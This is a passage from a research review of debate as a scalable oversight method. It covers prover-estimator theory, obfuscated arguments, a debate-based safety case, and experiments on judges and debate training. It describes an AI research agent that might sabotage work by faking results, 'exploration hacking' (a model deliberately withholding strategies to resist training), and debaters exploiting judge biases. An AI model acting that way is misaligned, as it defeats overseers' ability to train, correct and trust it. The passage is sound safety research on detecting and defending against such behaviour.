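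The same post suggests letting the opponent test whether the first debater can solve the kind of problem its argument relies on. In the prime number example, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask the first debater which range the factors lie in. The opponent knows the answer because it chose the primes. This approach works for some kinds of problem but not others.

### Putting a probability on every part

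Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer require the opponent to find the error. One player, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. If Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, the game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
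2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. From these numbers, anyone can work out his probability for each subclaim and the probability they imply for the current claim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to step 2.
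5. After a fixed number of splits, d, Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and a human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

Alice first receives a small reward that depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is. If he is certain that she is right, she receives 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the designers choose. After each split, and again after the judge's verdict, she receives

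(1/ρ^k) × direction × (new value − Bob's earlier probability)

Direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". After a split, the new value is, on average, the probability that Bob's numbers for the subclaims imply. At the end of the debate, the new value is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The exponent k counts down from d at the first split to 0 at the verdict, so each check is worth ρ times as much as the one before. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

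The growing rewards are meant to make lying unprofitable for Bob. If he starts with a false probability, he must later contradict himself or the judge. An honest Alice can then win more than she has lost so far.

An obfuscated argument might have the same 100 steps, in ten groups of ten, with exactly one false step. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not where the error is. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the ten groups is false, with each group 90 percent likely to be true. Alice picks a group and splits it, and Bob says that each of its steps is 99 percent likely to be true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the splits. If she picks a step at random and says that 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero and Bob wins without finding the error.

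Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with limited extra computation can hold her average reward close to what correct answers alone would earn. That extra computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. With ten subclaims the factor is about 10 billion, so the splits have to be small. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that requires the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure in practice, so training still has to find him.

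### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob can use the same numbers against a true conclusion, as a precise way of claiming that there must be an error somewhere. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and the designers have set ρ to 4. With two splits, Alice should receive 1/4³, or about 0.016, for a true answer if Bob is honest. If he gives the same probabilities as before, she loses this reward and gains only 0.01 at the end for saying that 99 percent was too low, so Bob does better by lying.

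The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the claim's probability of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's is at most ε, however the errors are related. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and 40 out of 60 do. Overturning the majority would require discrediting at least 10 of the 40. Choosing the 10 at random gives each favorable study a 25 percent chance of being discredited and always removes the majority. This is the most efficient way to overturn it, so the split is 4-stable. Bob could deny the claim only by giving badly wrong probabilities for many of the studies, which Alice could point out.

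The 100-step argument is not 4-stable, because each group of ten steps fails if any step in it is false. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, the group has a 10 percent chance of failing. The designers could set ρ to 10, and Bob would again do best to be honest. But the reward for a true answer would fall to 0.001, and developers would need on the order of 100 debates to get a useful training signal, about as many as if an opponent attacked steps at random.

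(The original version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

If every honest argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice loses when she makes that claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because false claims lose whether or not they are stable. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and leave prover-estimator debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

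Barnes was impressed by the theory but did not think it should much change people's views of how serious the problem is. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the work, she wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples from her original experiments. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look the same, and the new protocol still rejects many of them. She added that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, so it remains unclear how often people need unstable arguments.

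Another condition Irving named in the same discussion is that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, she may know where the flaw is and steer the debate away from it. Training two copies of one model helps, though the copies may share mistakes, as in other forms of debate.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, October 2026) presented an improved protocol for the same class of stable problems. Li also proved that no other protocol for this class can do better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it uses people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

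### The first training test

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, using multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played prover and estimator, and larger models from OpenAI and Google replaced the human judge.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Training barely changed the prover, whose KL divergence from its starting model hardly moved. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better, even after four days of training.

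Guan and Hou describe this as agents converging on degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. But the prover barely changed, so it did not converge on anything, and its poor play probably reflects what the small model could do to begin with. It also had little opportunity to learn, because the researchers updated it only once every five iterations and the main run had at most 100 iterations, enough for about 20 updates.

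The experiment provides very little evidence about whether the theory is correct. The theorems describe what happens if training reaches an equilibrium, and these models were far from one. The estimator also trained to match the larger models' verdicts on subclaims instead of to maximize the zero-sum reward, so the game differed slightly from the one in the proof. The debates were short, and nobody measured whether any arguments were obfuscated. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol.

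The estimator still failed to learn despite getting direct feedback on its probabilities, which suggests that estimating them well is hard in its own right. Guan and Hou propose first training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims and starting the game only once its probabilities are reliable. Other researchers have trained larger models under simpler debate rules, but a test of obfuscation would need models that can handle the subject and long arguments with hidden flaws.

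### A safety case based on debate

Developers can lay out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use in a document called a *safety case*. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data center. The argument rests on four claims:

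1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game, meaning that play is close to an equilibrium.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low during deployment.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with the techniques of 2025. They aimed to identify what was missing.

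The second claim has the most theoretical support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at an approximate equilibrium, where ε sets how strict the theorem's conditions are. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the theorem guarantees 95 percent accuracy only if Alice can split the problem stably and answer every subclaim on all but about 1 in 6,400 questions. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that real research questions allow stable arguments, and left that part of the safety case blank.

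The second claim also depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. As Charlie Steiner pointed out in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, if people tend to believe positive-sounding claims, Alice can exploit this because she both writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. She could also change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next. Cross-examination would help catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

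Support for the first claim is much weaker. Researchers know how to compute equilibria efficiently in games small enough that every strategy can be listed in a table, but a language model has far too many strategies for that. Even if ordinary training could find an equilibrium, a model might prevent it through *exploration hacking*, deliberately not trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counter-argument, to keep people from learning about it.

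Buhl and colleagues therefore call for *exploration guarantees*, evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get such evidence reliably. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward the agent should have been able to find. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much more reward the agent would gain by exploring further. The danger is at least realistic. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to hold back on certain tasks and found that the models could resist reinforcement learning on those tasks while still doing well on related ones.

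For the third claim, the developers would keep training the agent while they use it. Any of its answers or actions could be debated, and the developers would retrain it at regular intervals. This is the simplest part of the safety case, but it depends on the first two claims, because continued training only helps if the reward is reliable and the agent keeps exploring. Continued training also corrects the agent only after it makes a mistake, so for the fourth claim the developers have to show that the company can tolerate some mistakes.

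The fourth claim depends mostly on counting bad actions. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1 percent of them are bad, the expected number of bad actions is 20, which is acceptable if sabotage would take at least 100. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile agent exploits every error as fully as it can. The developers therefore reset the data center so that errors cannot build up from one run to the next. Experts would still have to estimate how many bad actions sabotage takes, and nobody has yet done this for a real system.

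As a further safeguard, a version of the agent would debate the finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper had a 20 percent chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would pass five in a row about 3 times in 10,000. But if it passes because of a bias that all the judges share, repeating the debate adds little protection.

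None of this is enough where a single action could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the agent could propose many actions and debate them before taking any, but are not confident that this would work.

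## What judges gain from reading a debate

A safety case based on debate depends on the judge picking the right side often enough for the reward to be useful. Most experiments measure how often the judge is right when the debaters are people or existing models that have not been trained to debate. The results range from large gains in accuracy to small losses, depending on what the judge can see, how capable the judge is and what the researchers compare debate with.

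### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In some versions, the judge can question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, because one model gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

In *assigned* consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this setup in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. In *open* consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway. Sides can also be assigned or freely chosen in a debate.

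This choice can reverse the result of an experiment. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and the judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The judge's accuracy is then

a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

In the made-up example below, an opponent makes the judge more suspicious of every answer, but especially of wrong ones.

| | t | f | Accuracy with assigned sides (a = 0.5) | Accuracy when the model chooses (a = 0.85) |
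|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | 82.5% |
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% | 78.5% |

Debate comes out 10 points ahead when sides are assigned and 4 points behind when the model chooses its side, although the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates in both cases.

The most important quantity for training is t − f, the extra reward a model can expect for being right. With assigned sides, the judge's accuracy is (1 + t − f)/2, so it measures exactly this. Open consultancy is closer to how people use models, but a judge who accepts everything scores highly on it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual debate experiments don't generalize to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

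### Judges who cannot see the text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions for human judges, first with one turn per debater and then with two. The judges could also look at the text, but only for a limited time. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

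Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge, who saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted. They also used longer debates and more skilled debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The texts were science fiction stories, so judges could hardly ever guess the answer from general knowledge. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had checked against the story. The two debaters together could therefore reveal about 1.8 percent of an average story per round. The judge decided when to stop and received a score of

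log₂ p − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer. Under this rule, another round was worth its cost if it raised p from 80 to at least 83 percent.

Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of assigned consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge in 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, while the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 percent of the debates they got wrong. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as the people or models arguing became more skilled. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

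In 2024, Khan and colleagues got language models to debate well enough to help judges, partly by selecting the models' most persuasive arguments. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger consultants made them less accurate, as Michael and colleagues had predicted.

Hiding the text from the judge makes it easier for debate to help. The judge starts with almost no information, and a verified quotation is a fact that neither side can dispute. If one debater leaves out an inconvenient passage, the other can quote it. Debate is therefore partly a search for evidence, and a judge can benefit from that search even if they can't follow a difficult argument. Some real material is too long for a person to read, so judges sometimes face this handicap in practice. But a judge who lacks expertise can have all the evidence and still not understand it.

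### Judges who see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the two situations on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judge models, including itself. On reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, debate beat both assigned consultancy and the judge's unaided answer, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it could read the text.

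On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat assigned consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The weakest and strongest judges both did better without a debate. Of the two in between, one did slightly better with debate and the other showed no significant difference. Neither adding rounds nor choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made a difference.

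The same researchers also let the model choose its own side, and it chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they did slightly worse when the model had chosen correctly, which means a slightly lower t in the example above, and much better when it had chosen wrongly, which means a much lower f.

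Those models are now more than two years old, but tests of newer ones have not settled the question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* used expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and at least one was right. After a standard debate, a weaker judge was right 49.2 percent of the time, no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

When the models instead looked for the exact point where they disagreed, and could adopt each other's answers, the judge's accuracy rose to 62.1 percent. In the researchers' account of why this works, the judge accepts whatever the two models agree on, so the improvement may have come from the models correcting each other, with little contribution from the judge. The researchers also assume that both models are honest.

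*Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) reported mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges did at least as well when they saw the models' answers without any arguments. When both models were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading a debate made this worse.

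### When a critic helps

Three months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Naman Goyal got better results with more recent models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a generator solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of the generator, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the generator defended its own solution without a critic.

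The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate when most answers are right. The F1 score for accepted answers combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for rejected answers. If 61 percent of answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 61 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

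Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. For one of the three, the gain fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancies. The gains in these three pairs came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. This helps training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the generator to repeat its mistake.

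A June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* added three mathematics tests and reported gains over consultancy in five of eight cases. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight.

| Task | Generator and judge | Answer alone | Answer and its defense | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
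| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In mathematics, every judge did worse when the generator was allowed to defend its answer, as it does in consultancy. One of the five gains over consultancy is therefore not a gain over reading the answer alone. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge would have done just as well with only the answer. Debate clearly improved on the answer alone in four of the eight cases.

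For the pairs that improved in the original experiments, leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of the judge's verdicts. The critic, however, contributed more than extra computation. When the researchers gave two judges a second consultant instead of a critic on code, neither judge improved significantly.

The pairs that improved met both earlier conditions: the critic was more accurate than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as accurate as the judge working from the answer alone, so it had little to offer. Every generator was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough to improve a pair.

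For the pairs that improved, the judge did some checking of its own in at least 91 percent of its correct verdicts after a debate. For gpt-oss on code, this figure was 82 percent in consultancies but 31 percent in debates, where the judge mostly summarized the arguments.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each behavior. In one problem, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the generator's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge learned the correct minimum and tried n = 3 and s = 3. It rejected the program because a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5.

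In the other example, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n = 0. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly claimed in it that the code handled this input separately, and confidently dismissed the objection.

It isn't clear how much the checking mattered. Both conditions failed for the same two pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even the judges that improved seem to have relied heavily on the critic. On one set of tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 88 percent of right answers when the critic was right about the answer, but only 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong about hard questions, which explains some of this drop. Still, the researchers suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critics' verdicts without checking them.

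In the comments on the June update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favor debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in balanced proportions. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, at 11 points on logic, 8 on code and 3 to 5 on mathematics for the pairs that improved, but they were still statistically significant.

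The same commenter also objected, fairly, that this was not really adversarial debate because the critic was free to agree. The experiments show how much an independent second opinion helps a judge, but a critic rewarded for winning may help less.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

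Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate about the statements they were judging. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The study collected 507 human decisions but spread them over five conditions. The debate percentages come from 92 people, who gave 38 correct answers before reading the debate and 53 after.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Before anyone had read anything, the debate group was 10 points below the consultancy group. People who are guessing may guess differently the second time, so a group that starts unusually low will tend to improve anyway. If 92 people guessed at random, at least 53 would be right about 9 percent of the time. Another group started at 52 percent and reached 63 percent after reading a debate, which suggests the benefit is real, although that increase was not statistically significant after correction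 for multiple tests.

Participants were right more often when they were more confident. Across these two groups, 61 percent of the answers given after a debate were right, compared with 74 percent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Developers who use debates to label training data could therefore discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about.

Language models did not benefit as consistently. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

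The contrast in the paper's title is stronger than these results support. The commercial models already answered most questions correctly, so there were far fewer mistakes for debate to correct than there were with people. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13 percent of the time before a debate and 8 percent after it. But the model may have kept to the false belief just because it was following instructions, so this result is weak evidence about whether debate can correct a model's own mistakes.

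### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Assigned consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a more demanding one. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its own answers were right for three of the four questions.

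Before talking to the model, participants were right 55 percent of the time. Afterward, they were right 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Someone who always accepted the model's answers would have scored 75 percent. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall four-point gain from reading them was not statistically significant.

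In 72 conversations, participants gave the right answer despite the model's mistake. In 40 of these, they noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues point out that these strategies may not work on a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

More time and outside sources did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They had seen GPT-4's answers, which were right 75 percent of the time. The freelancers were right 74 percent of the time on average, or 73 percent if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

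Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original success may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models come to know more than people. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), including Recchia, have since studied debate itself in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

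### Why the results differ

Deferring to the model becomes harder to beat as models improve. In the notation used earlier, a judge who always defers has an accuracy of a, and a judge who reads debates does better only if

(1 − a) × (1 − f) > a × (1 − t)

The left side is the share of all answers that the judge correctly rejects, and the right side is the share that the judge wrongly rejects. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time and debate exposes 70 percent of its errors. The judge then correctly rejects 3.5 out of every 100 answers. If the judge also rejects four of the 95 right answers, deferring to the model would have been more accurate.

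This standard makes sense for someone deciding what to believe, but less sense for training, because a judge who always defers gives every answer the same reward and the generator learns nothing. Debate can therefore provide better rewards than deferring even when it provides worse answers. Experiments with freely chosen sides are more informative when they report t and f separately, as the 2024 Gemini experiments effectively did.

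How much debate helps depends on the task, because some objections are much easier to check than others. Most of the clear successes involve something a judge can verify without expertise, such as a quotation from a story, an input that breaks a program or a square that doesn't fit the pattern in a puzzle. On the expert-level questions, where debate did no better than chance, the judge may have needed the debaters' knowledge to decide which of them was right. This would also explain why access to evidence matters so much, since a hidden text gives the debaters plenty of facts that are new to the judge and easy to confirm.

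The judge also has to be capable enough to use the debate, but not so capable that it has nothing to learn. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tested debate on questions designed to test truthfulness. Judges with more general ability did better, but more capable debaters did not do better overall, which is expected when both debaters improve together, since one of them always loses. The paper also compared debate with three other oversight games, including one about finding backdoors in code. For a given gap in ability, debate gave the weaker overseer the best chance of success, but in all four games that chance fell as the stronger model improved.

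### Juries

Judges' biases remain a problem even when judges are capable and have the evidence available. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, for example, rhetorical tricks swayed verdicts toward whichever side used them. One proposed remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury.

If each judge is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 65 percent of the time and a vote of seven is right 71 percent of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 45 percent, a majority vote of three is right 43 percent of the time and a vote of seven only 39 percent. A panel therefore needs judges whose biases differ.

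Voting gave the highest accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiments with people, but most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Majority votes were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8 percent of the time before and 65.3 percent after. Individuals were right 61 percent of the time after reading a debate, without any voting. Discussion did not help. Groups were right 63 percent of the time before talking for three to ten minutes and 62 percent afterward.

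Discussion did more harm among language models. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold true beliefs and others false ones. During the discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 percent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 percent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority adopted the majority's answer 54 percent of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Even without that requirement, outnumbered judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one.

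Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent, and judges in the minority were more likely to change their minds when they were wrong than when they were right. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges made no significant difference. These results suggest that variety matters more than panel size, but the members of the mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come only from using different models.

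## Training models to win debates

A debate can help a judge reach the right verdict without improving the generator. Training is meant to improve the generator. Kenton and colleagues would use only its first answer in deployment, because the critic and any later turns are there to produce an accurate reward. Experiments on debate training therefore need to measure the accuracy of both the judge and the generator's first answer.

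These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 80 percent of answers are right, and a judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 80 percent of the time. A harsh critic lowers these acceptance rates to 40 and 10 percent, and the judge is now correct only half the time. But a right answer still receives 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, so the generator's incentive to be right is unchanged.

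### Early experiments on reading questions

The first attempts to train debaters could only measure the judge's accuracy, because the experimenters told each debater which answer to defend. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions and hid the text from the judge. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. Its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer.

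The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. But stronger debaters did not clearly make a given judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain in judge accuracy with a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments, and the debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, then each wrote a second statement after reading the other's first.

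To produce training data, a debater wrote two versions of its opening statement and two second statements to follow each version. This gave three pairs to compare. A statement's score, r, was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one text is better than another, but the researchers also used the size of the difference:

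target preference for statement 1 over statement 2 = σ(7 × (r₁ − r₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If the judge's confidence is 0.6 after one statement and 0.5 after the other, the model is trained to prefer the first with 67 percent probability. If the difference in confidence is large, the target is close to 100 percent.

The model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself from the same training run rose from 31 percent before this training to 67 percent after it. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Models trained as consultants also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate.

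The debaters almost doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The consultants also seemed to learn quirks of the particular judge. When the researchers switched to an untrained GPT-4o judge, the debaters' relative win rates hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the judges, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

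Refutation did little to help the judge, who was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's statements. A single round of debate, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as two rounds. In this experiment, the judge mostly benefited from seeing the evidence for both sides.

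### Simulating training with best-of-n

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n sampling to test whether debate would improve the generator's answers. The method applies best-of-n to both players:

1. The generator writes 50 solutions to a problem, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge reads each solution with one critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
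3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score if the critic draws m critiques and uses the most damaging one.
4. They then calculate how often the generator would submit a correct solution if it drew n solutions and chose the one with the highest score from step 3.

Steps 3 and 4 need no new samples. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the probability that best-of-n selects the one ranked k is

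(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10. The researchers can therefore vary the pressure on the generator and the critic separately. The made-up example below shows what a stronger critic is supposed to add.

| Solution | Judge's scores after three different critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
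| Right | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

The right solution wins if the critic always uses its most damaging critique, but the wrong one wins if the critic picks a critique at random, because only one of the three critiques exposes the mistake.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator and critic and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as judge. They covered 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and Lean proofs, each of which Sonnet solved at most 60 percent of the time. Without a critic, choosing among more solutions raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose, as in the overoptimization curves for reward models.

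Adding a critic reduced this problem on the programming and Lean tasks and made the selected solutions more accurate. Letting the generator reply to the critic improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on Lean. Giving the generator the same amount of text to think with instead helped less on programming and puzzles, so extra computation does not fully explain the benefit of replying.

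Making the critic choose its most damaging critique, however, had no measurable effect on overall accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, but selecting the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Most of the benefit was therefore similar to that of getting several second opinions.

On half of the ten programming problems, a more damaging critique did help, usually because it contained a specific counterexample. In one problem, a random walk starts at the center of a tree with N branches of length M, and the program has to calculate the expected number of steps needed to visit every point. The generator had extrapolated a formula from a single example. For two branches of length 1, this formula gives 6. One critique wrongly confirmed this value, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance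 of being correct. The most damaging critique put the correct value at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The true value is 5. The walk takes one step to reach an end, one to return to the center, and then three more on average to reach the other end. So the critique's conclusion that the formula was wrong was correct, but the judge accepted a counterexample with an arithmetic mistake. Such a judge might be persuaded just as easily to reject a correct program.

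The lack of benefit from a stronger critic is only weak evidence that training a critic is useless. The experiment was too small to detect modest gains, and the generator may not have been optimized hard enough to defeat an ordinary critic. Best-of-n also selects from answers the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce a trick that works on every problem, even if the original model almost never used it.

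### A critic with the last word

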